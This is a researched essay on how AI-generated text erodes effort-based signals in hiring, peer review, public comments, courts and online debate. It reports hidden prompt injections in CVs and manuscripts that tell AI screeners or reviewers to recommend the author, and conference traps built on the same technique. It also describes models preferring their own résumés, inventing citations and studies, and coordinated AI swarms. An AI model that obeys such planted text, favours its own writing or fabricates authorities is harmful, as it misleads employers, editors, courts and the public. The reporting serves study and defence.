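AI-written letters may still reflect some of the applicant's effort. Most workers submitted the tool's draft with little or no change, but the same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing. Each standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for such letters. Part of this difference may arise because workers spend more time on the jobs that suit them best.

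### How employers respond

On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on workers' records. The correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22% after the tool's launch. A record of completed work is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one, so this shift puts them at a disadvantage. They are also a growing group. In Galdin and Silbert's data, workers who had never been hired on the platform sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 13% before.

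Galdin and Silbert suggest better screening that applicants cannot game with AI, or short trial contracts that let an employer see someone's work. Other employers can rely on supervised tests, interviews and referrals. All of these would make selection burdensome again, but for different people. Tests take applicants' time, interviews take employers' time, and referrals favour people who already know somebody at the firm.

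Employers can respond more cheaply by letting AI read the applications, but this can create a new bias. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports experiments in which language models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves to ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. The preference was stronger in larger models. If employers screen with such models, applicants who write their own résumés could lose out for reasons unrelated to the job, and would have good reason to use the model the employer is likely to use. The experiments tested models rather than real hiring decisions, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

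Some job applicants hide instructions to AI screeners in their CVs. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a method for finding hidden instructions in documents, reports numerous examples. Almost all of them were instructions to recommend hiring the candidate or to do something similar.

### How many peer reviews AI writes

Editors take a detailed peer review as evidence that somebody competent read the paper closely. As with cover letters, this inference is sound only while a detailed review is hard to write without reading the paper. The best data come from machine-learning conferences, which review and publish research papers much as journals do and have grown quickly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice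 as many as the year before. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. Reviewers are almost always unpaid, and many are graduate students or other early-career researchers, so they have a reason to hand the work to AI.

The most widely discussed estimate concerns the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose reviews are public. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the reviews through an AI-text detector sold by the company Pangram. The detector classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as entirely AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI to improve their grammar, but having it write the whole review could break the conference's code of ethics.

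Pangram puts the detector's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written, at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, it would mislabel about 8 of ICLR's roughly 76,000 reviews if people had written all of them. Emi also tested the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, and it did not classify any as fully AI-written. These figures come from the company that sells the detector, but the true error rate would have to be far higher for false positives to explain the result.

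It is much harder to distinguish a review that AI wrote from one that AI polished. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's detector with a new one on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

| Classification | Pangram's detector | *Sem-Detect*'s detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 24% | 5% |
| Human-written, refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows how much AI was actually used in these reviews. Both detectors flagged AI use in more than half of them, so the conclusion that most involved AI seems safer than any estimate of how many AI wrote outright. That share could be anywhere from a twentieth to a quarter, or outside that range if both detectors are wrong.

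Detectors can also miss AI text. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites a biomedical study in which common detectors mistook 83% of AI-written reviews for human ones. It also cites an estimate that AI wrote about 20% of reviews at ICLR and 12% at the journal Nature Communications in 2025, compared with almost none before 2022. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) likewise finds a rising share at ICLR from 2022 to 2025. Its detector correctly classified all 320 ICLR reviews in a test, but the researchers had trained it on those same reviews, so the perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

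AI use may also affect which papers are accepted. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and infers that reviewers were using AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews. Reviewers who rely on AI may instead be more lenient or less attentive to begin with. Papers with more AI-written text received lower scores, the opposite of what the résumé experiments might suggest. But people wrote or at least supervised many of the reviews, and the papers may have been weaker.

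Emi also cites the economist Alex Imas, who argues that AI reviews could crowd out human judgement within a few review cycles because they are much easier to produce. Imas adds that checking the quality of an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. An editor therefore can't easily restore the signal by reading the reviews more carefully.

### Hidden instructions and traps

If reviewers paste papers into a chatbot, authors can try to influence what it writes. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 papers on a preprint server with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the AI to recommend acceptance, two asked for both, and three gave a detailed outline for the review. Eighteen is a tiny number compared with the tens of thousands of papers that a large conference receives. But *PhantomLint*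 reports that the organisers of a leading conference, the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found similar text in papers they had already accepted.

The following year, ICML's organisers used the same technique to catch reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two rules. One banned any use of language models in reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Reviewers stated which rule they preferred, and the organisers did not apply the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive rule.

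For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident. They also checked every suspicious review by hand. They calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged at least one review written under the ban.

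This caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. Each rejected paper had one of these 506 people as its nominated contributor to the reviewing work.

The trap has a very low risk of false accusations, but it is easy to evade. Some models ignore the instruction, and a reviewer can remove it or rewrite the output. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous post-conference survey with 1,486 respondents. In it, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one use that the rule prohibited. The respondents may not be typical, but the trap probably missed many violations.

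ICLR was more cautious. In November 2025, it announced that it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews needed a closer look, and would punish people only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Its organisers later ran two detectors on every review. When both classified a review as entirely AI-written, the organisers told the area chair, a senior researcher who supervises the reviews of a group of papers and recommends a decision on each. The area chair then considered this along with other signs of poor quality.

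### Who bears the cost

These safeguards take a lot of work. ICLR used software to find references to nonexistent papers, but the software made many mistakes, for instance when an author had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore checked each paper with a suspicious reference before ICLR rejected it. At ICML, area chairs had to replace deleted reviews, and the conference rejected some papers after other reviewers had already spent time on them. A rejection for one author's violation also penalized any co-authors.

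Organisers have also tried to make authors share the work of reviewing. ICML requires authors to nominate one qualified reviewer per paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help with reviewing or organising. These rules give prolific authors some reason to submit less, and they supply reviewers in proportion to submissions. But they also bring in people who may not want to review, and who are probably the most likely to let AI do it.

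Others object that traps damage the trust they are supposed to protect. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid test phrases in its 2026 submissions. According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy*, the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who kept quiet about it might still have penalised them.

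argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post, argues that the proposed remedies give people more work, which leads them to hand even more of it to AI. If so, enforcement could feed the problem it is supposed to solve. One reviewer who carefully reads every paper does little to stop this, because the other reviewers still face the same workload and deadlines.

### Whether AI reviews are better

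If AI reviews are as good as human ones, conferences might not need to fight them. The ICML experiment is the most direct test of allowing limited help. Dudík reports that the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the ban or to the permissive rule. The choice of rule had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5–7% longer. This is reassuring about modest assistance, but many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, so the two groups' behaviour probably differed less than the rules did. The experiment also did not test reviews written entirely by AI.

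King and Worthington (2026) make a much stronger claim in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, which is that AI reviews are better than even the best human ones. They compared AI reviews with human reviews of the same papers, taken from a service that pays academics to comment on drafts before journal submission. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, the comparison covered 134 human reviews of 124 papers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the AI reviews. Another company's model, GPT-5.5, judged the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

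Using another company's model as the judge avoids the simplest form of self-preference, but AI judges may still favour AI-written text in general. The editors' verdict is therefore more convincing, though it covers only ten pairs. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, finds the paper interesting but thinks its evidence does not support its headline. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Studies disagree on whether humans or AI write better reviews of journal manuscripts. King and Worthington cite two comparisons. In one, of 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models, journals and measures of quality, so neither settles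 the question. AAAI kept its human reviewers and added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, which gave authors and editors extra comments.

Even if AI reviews are better on average, replacing human reviewers could make science more uniform. King and Worthington warn that AI tends towards conventional ideas and could push papers towards similar arguments and conclusions. They still consider it realistic for some journals to drop routine human reviews. An author would submit a paper with an AI review, produced using the journal's official instructions, and a reply to that review, and an editor would decide. Musgrave describes the criticism that such instructions would lock in whatever standards dominated the discipline when they were written. A human reviewer with narrow views affects only the papers they read, and an author can hope for a different reviewer at the next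 journal. Trying another journal would help much less if it used the same model with similar instructions.

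## Public comments, court filings and automated government

Legislators read letters partly to learn what voters want, and agencies invite comments on draft rules so that people can object before the rules take effect. Courts read each side's filings and give reasons that the loser can challenge on appeal. The working draft *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes such processes as a loop in which people send input, officials process it, and the published decision lets people contest the result and decide what to ask for next. AI can now write the input, sort it and draft the response.

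The loop depends on input taking some effort. Comments and appeals take time to write, which has kept the volume within what staff can read. Many agencies must also by law process whatever arrives, so they are easy to overload even without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many public records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents.

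### Letters to legislators

Most citizens know little about any particular policy, so legislators have good reason to listen most to people who feel strongly about it. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, explain that letters have long helped legislators identify these people. Writing a letter, like tailoring a job application, takes effort, which suggests that the writer cares. Letters are much weaker evidence of this if AI can write thousands of them.

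In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators would treat AI-written letters differently. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that undergraduates wrote left- and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, on these letters and had it write more. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that the researchers sent about 32,000 emails to over 7,000 state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3. Response rates differed by only 2 percentage points overall and did not differ on three of the six issues.

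GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model would probably write letters that are even harder to tell apart from a student's. But a reply is weak evidence of influence, since an office may answer every constituent while the legislator ignores the letters when voting. The experiment also did not test what happens when an office receives far more letters than it can answer.

AI can help with the replies too. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes two experiments by Kreps and Jakesch (2023), which suggest that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. This would help offices that cannot keep up with their mail. But if AI writes both the letter and the reply, the exchange could satisfy a constituent even though no one in the office has learned what the constituent wanted.

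### An email campaign against clean-air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have added fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an agenda item usually gets five or fewer comments.

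A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant had used the platform to run the opposition campaign. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing individual letters, which are harder to recognise as part of a campaign than identical ones. But it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate messages.

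The district's cybersecurity staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders to check whether they had written the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed sending a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if these five were a random sample of all the senders, the share of false comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who had never written to the agency may have been surprised by the question and so more likely to answer it. The district said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion.

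It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But the consultant said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules, and a US attorney had warned the board that the federal government would challenge them in court. The margin was two votes, so any of these pressures could have decided the result, even if its influence was modest.

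Others have since made similar allegations. Planning Magazine reported in June 2026 that San Francisco Bay Area residents had denied sending comments on local pollution rules. It also described a British service that uses AI to send a citizen's objection to every housing project under review. In March 2026, California lawmakers urged the state's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the rejected rules and so has a stake in the outcome.

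Identity checks would catch comments sent in other people's names, which are one source of synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a problem would remain even if every sender were real. A long, well-argued comment is another signal that is informative because it takes effort to produce, and AI reduces that effort. Officials can therefore misjudge public opinion even when nobody has lied to them.

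They also compare official attention to a shared resource that everyone has reason to overuse. Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments, and ten groups send 100 each. If one group uses AI to send 1,000, the agency receives 1,900 and reads 1,000 of them at random. About 526 of these come from that group and about 53 from each of the others, so the others have reason to send more too. Once all ten groups send 1,000, the agency again reads about 100 from each, but 9,000 comments go unread. If one group then went back to sending 100, only about 11 of its comments would be read. This situation passes the one-change test for a structural risk, unlike the Los Angeles campaign, which one consultant could have called off.

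An agency could avoid some of this by weighing arguments and ignoring how many people make them. Twenty thousand letters that raise the same legal objection need only one answer. This is harder when the question is whether households will accept a new fee, because the number of people who object then matters. The agency could also use AI to sort the comments, but the AI's mistakes would then affect whose comments officials read.

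### More people in court without a lawyer

A person can bring a case in a US federal court without a lawyer, known as filing pro se, but this is difficult because the complaint has to show that the court may hear the case and give enough facts to support a claim. For two decades, self-represented people brought or defended about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that this share has risen sharply since 2023. They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year, including complaints written by lawyers.

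| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases | Complaints flagged as containing AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

The case counts use fiscal years, which begin in October, while the detector results use calendar years. In early 2026 the detector flagged 18% of complaints. By May, self-represented people had filed 29,323 cases that year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

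Almost all of the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is setting out what happened. Patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise, barely increased. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a local cause seems unlikely.

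Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so there is no group of courts without it to use as a comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the paper on this point, but attributes a firmer conclusion to Shah and Levy than their draft contains. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, suggests that rising consumer debt could also have driven people to court. He notes that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession.

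Economic trouble may explain part of the new increase, but probably not most of it. The 2025 count was 79% above the earlier average, and the self-represented share of cases had stayed close to 11% through the Great Recession. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise in the rate of self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%. The rise remained after adjustments for earlier trends and other factors, which strengthens the evidence. But both papers cover the same courts over much the same period, so they aren't two independent tests of whether AI was the cause.

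Each case also now creates more work for courts. The average self-represented case in the second quarter of 2025 generated 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Because the number of self-represented cases also grew, their total docket entries per court rose by 158%. These figures cover the 54 of 94 districts with complete docket data.

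The courts have coped so far. About the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic, though it is unclear how judges and their staff absorbed the extra work. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and it has added few in decades. A person who decides not to file spares the courts one case among tens of thousands and may give up a valid claim.

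Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the share dismissed rose only slightly after ChatGPT's release, from about 60% to 63%. It should have risen much more if AI mainly encouraged people to bring hopeless cases. The share settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and fewer than 1% ended in a clear win both before and after the release. Because there were more cases, settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500.

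Several hundred more people each quarter reach a settlement without a lawyer, which is the best evidence here that AI widens access to law. But dismissals rose by more than two for each extra settlement. The counts do not distinguish settlements that pay fair compensation from small payments made to end a nuisance. Cases that take longer than 180 days could end differently.

### Invented citations

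Language models sometimes invent court decisions or attribute false quotations to real ones. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of rulings that deal with these fabrications. It had an estimated 712 entries in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 by early May 2026 and, according to the company Vaquill AI, 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

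These are mostly cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database therefore misses fabrications that nobody noticed and filings that a judge ignored without comment. It also leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI. Some of the growth presumably reflects judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. The count is useful as a minimum, but it does not show what share of filings contain invented citations. The total is small next to the roughly 300,000 civil suits that the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* says reach federal district courts each year.

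Self-represented people account for many of the entries, and courts often only warn them. Lawyers are more likely to face a fine or a referral to their professional body. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which paid legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering.

Inventing a citation now takes no effort, but the other side and the judge still have to search for the case to be sure it doesn't exist. A single lawyer who checks citations carefully saves a judge little of this work.

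### When officials use AI

Invented authorities have also appeared in legal decisions. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order and sent the case back. Charlotin attributes fabricated and misrepresented case law in that matter to both a prosecutor and a judge. The previous month, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In both cases another court reviewed the decision and found the error. Such review offers less protection if the losing party cannot afford to appeal, or if the false material is harder to check than a case citation.

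Hartzog and Silbey (2025) give two examples from the US executive branch in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They report that the Food and Drug Administration handed parts of its approval process to an AI system called Elsa, which employees say invents studies and misrepresents real ones. Since employees noticed these errors, at least some of them were still checking its output. They also report that the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut federal spending, used AI to analyse government data, including records that agencies had deliberately kept separate. Both examples come from press reports, which do not show how often officials rejected an AI system's advice.

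Having a person approve each result may not be enough. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that a court can question an official under oath about the real reason for a decision. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model, because its written explanation may not match how it produced the answer. An AI system can also make millions of decisions, too many for people to review individually, and its developer may treat the details as trade secrets. Agencies could use a second AI system to check the first, but someone would still have to understand and trust the second. Human officials can also conceal their reasons, but they handle fewer cases and face personal consequences if caught.

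Hartzog and Silbey draw a much broader conclusion, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that institutions keep their authority and adapt to change because people inside them use judgement, question decisions and take responsibility. In their view, even ordinary use of AI, without misuse or malfunction, weakens institutions in three ways: people lose expertise when they hand over skilled work, automation removes the points at which someone might object, and colleagues deal less with one another.

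In one of their examples, a person receives a tax bill for $100,000. The tax authority says that its AI system is accurate and unbiased but cannot explain how the system reached the figure. The taxpayer then has no reasoning to contest and cannot tell whether the system would treat a similar person the same way. This is a convincing argument against relying on such a system for that decision, but a less convincing one against every use of AI in government. If an official uses AI to find a relevant rule, then reads the rule and explains how it applies, the taxpayer still has an explanation to challenge.

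The court data do little to settle the dispute, because they mostly concern AI used by people who bring cases, whereas Hartzog and Silbey mainly worry about AI inside institutions. The data do show that a large increase in AI-assisted filings need not quickly lead to longer cases or very different results. They also show that many people with a claim worth settling may never have reached court under the older system, a problem Hartzog and Silbey give less attention.

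Courts and agencies could protect themselves by making participation harder again. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to introduce more complicated forms or paid priority channels, which would favour people with money and professional help. Some judges already impose limits in individual cases. In April 2026 a federal court in Maryland gave a self-represented litigant a warning and a page limit over an invented citation.

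The alternative is to handle more cases with the same number of judges. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or lower courts, and mention a new court that would use AI for most of the initial sorting of the simplest cases. Such a court might give people with small claims a quicker answer. Whether they could contest it would depend on a judge still reading the case and giving reasons.

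## Coordinated AI accounts and false agreement in public debate

The Los Angeles email campaign tried to convince a regulator's board that the public opposed its rules. An operator with enough social media accounts can try to mislead the public itself about what most people think. People judge an issue partly by what others like them seem to believe, so this can work even if the accounts offer no new facts or arguments.

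### From botnets to swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal Science published in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

- They keep persistent identities and memory.
- They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies.
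- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

Older botnets, which are networks of automated accounts, mostly repeat a message so often that the platform's ranking system shows it to more people. They rely on fixed scripts and schedules that people set by hand. If a town were debating whether to close a street to cars, an older botnet might post nearly the same slogan from 500 accounts. A swarm of 500 AI accounts could include one that seems to belong to a nurse worried about her drive to work, and another to a cyclist who used to support the closure. Each would have months of posts about other subjects. If the cyclist's change of mind drew the most sympathetic replies, other accounts would start to post similar stories.

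This variety makes a swarm harder to catch, because detectors usually look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. Schroeder and colleagues compare swarms with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so it may not have failed completely. They argue that AI could remove the limits human labour put on the agency's cost and speed. But an operation that writes posts more cheaply still has to get people outside its network to read them.

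### Why independence matters

A swarm of AI accounts can create synthetic consensus by spreading the same view through communities that rarely overlap, and by liking posts that support the view so that they look popular. A reader then sees the view from people who seem to have nothing in common, and reasonably takes their agreement as evidence for it. But the agreement is not evidence, because one operator controls all the accounts.

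Statistics gives a way to measure how much agreement is worth. Suppose $n$ people each estimate how many jobs a new factory will bring. Their errors average out to zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two people have correlation $r$. The variance of the average estimate is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

If the estimates were independent, $r$ would be 0 and the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The $n$ correlated estimates are therefore only as informative as

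$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.1$, a thousand voices count as about 10. Adding more barely helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, so a million voices would also count as about 10.

Real people's opinions are correlated too, since they read the same news and influence one another. If $r$ is 0.01, a thousand people already count as about 91 independent people. A swarm can reduce this number further without adding any votes of its own, because real people who believe the false consensus repeat it, and their opinions become more correlated.

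The formula also overstates how much a swarm's opinions reveal, because it assumes that errors cancel out on average, whereas an operator chooses the direction of the error. Suppose 200 residents discuss the street closure and 80 of them (40%) support it. If an operator adds 100 accounts that all support it, support appears to be 180 out of 300, or 60%. Someone who took these for 300 independent opinions would calculate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points and be confident that most residents were in favour.

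### How persuasive AI is in conversation

The strongest evidence about AI swarms concerns their ability to persuade people one at a time. It comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The study consisted of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

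| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, compared with an AI limited to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

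An account that answers with 300 words in under a second would soon be recognized as automated. A swarm that imitates people would have to write at roughly human speed and length, and would probably lose most of the advantage of speed and length. But each account would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and one operator could run thousands of such accounts at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. So the effect extends to behaviour, at least when little money is at stake.

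These effects faded. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. If a swarm held one such conversation with one in twenty voters, the average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points months later. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations have a larger effect.

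Even the 0.6 is probably too high, because the participants were paid and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations that long are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. The experiments also tested one persuader at a time, so they don't show how much a false consensus adds to the effect.

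### AI accounts on real platforms

Evidence from real platforms is more direct but involves less advanced systems. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests, and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and about three-quarters seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Several of the others repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites, and a search for those links led to 1,140 accounts. They named this group fox8 after one of the sites.

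The accounts in the fox8 botnet used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Each followed about 13 others in the group, and pairs of them were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as pairs in a comparison group of people who had mentioned AI. These patterns exposed the botnet, whereas software for detecting AI-written text could not reliably tell its tweets from human ones. But the first clue was that the operator had not filtered out ChatGPT's refusals. This search would have missed a more careful operator, so fox8 is weak evidence of how many such botnets existed.

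Menczer also co-wrote the Science article, which cites a simulation by his group, *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (2019), for the claim that agents could infiltrate vulnerable communities and win followers there. The simulation is weaker evidence than fox8 about what happens on real platforms, because it assumes how users behave and can't show that they behave that way.

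The most recent assessment comes from Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on risks to African countries that shares its first author with the Science article. As of October 2026, they found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of capability:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
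2. People direct many accounts with distinct AI-made identities.
3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

Fox8 probably belongs at the second level of this scale, because its accounts all mixed tweets, replies and retweets in similar proportions, which suggests a fixed program. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues regard the fourth level as speculative and expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. People can supply local knowledge and trusted accounts, while AI supplies volume and translation. AI performs much worse in many African languages than in English, which limits what a swarm could do in those languages but also weakens the tools that would detect one.

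An operation in October 2026 followed this mixed pattern. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos, probably made with AI, that accused a Democratic Senate candidate of misconduct. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, their name for a group of Russian operators. A month-old account with few followers posted the videos on X, and 15 suspected bots shared them at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One video got about 857,000 views within a day. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools also repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video that appeared that day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

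The bots may have helped, but the large accounts probably gave the videos most of their audience. Researchers say these accounts had spread Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. An operator who can pay for an established audience has less need to build one with thousands of fake accounts.

### What observers found in the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Cyabra, which sells social media monitoring, studied about 274,000 posts on six races. It estimated that one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, which summarises a New York Times report. Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If both estimates are roughly right, fake accounts produced many posts but drew very few of the views. Cyabra also said that people ran some of the fake profiles by hand.

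After the election, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* similarly reported that the expected surge in foreign activity around election day did not happen, and that there was no sign of hacked voting systems. The research firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger had used more than 50 fake accounts, 1,000 bots and 150,000 posts in early October, but it was also targeting Israel and the coming French elections. A New York Times report, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*, described foreign meddling as subdued and said that Russian campaigns against Democrats gained little traction.

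The domestic use of AI was much more visible. Campaigns and their supporters spent over $187 million promoting close to 300 AI-generated ads, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Two Democrats attacked in such ads won, but they might have won by more without them. The ads were open campaigning and did not fake a crowd, so they are poor evidence about swarms.

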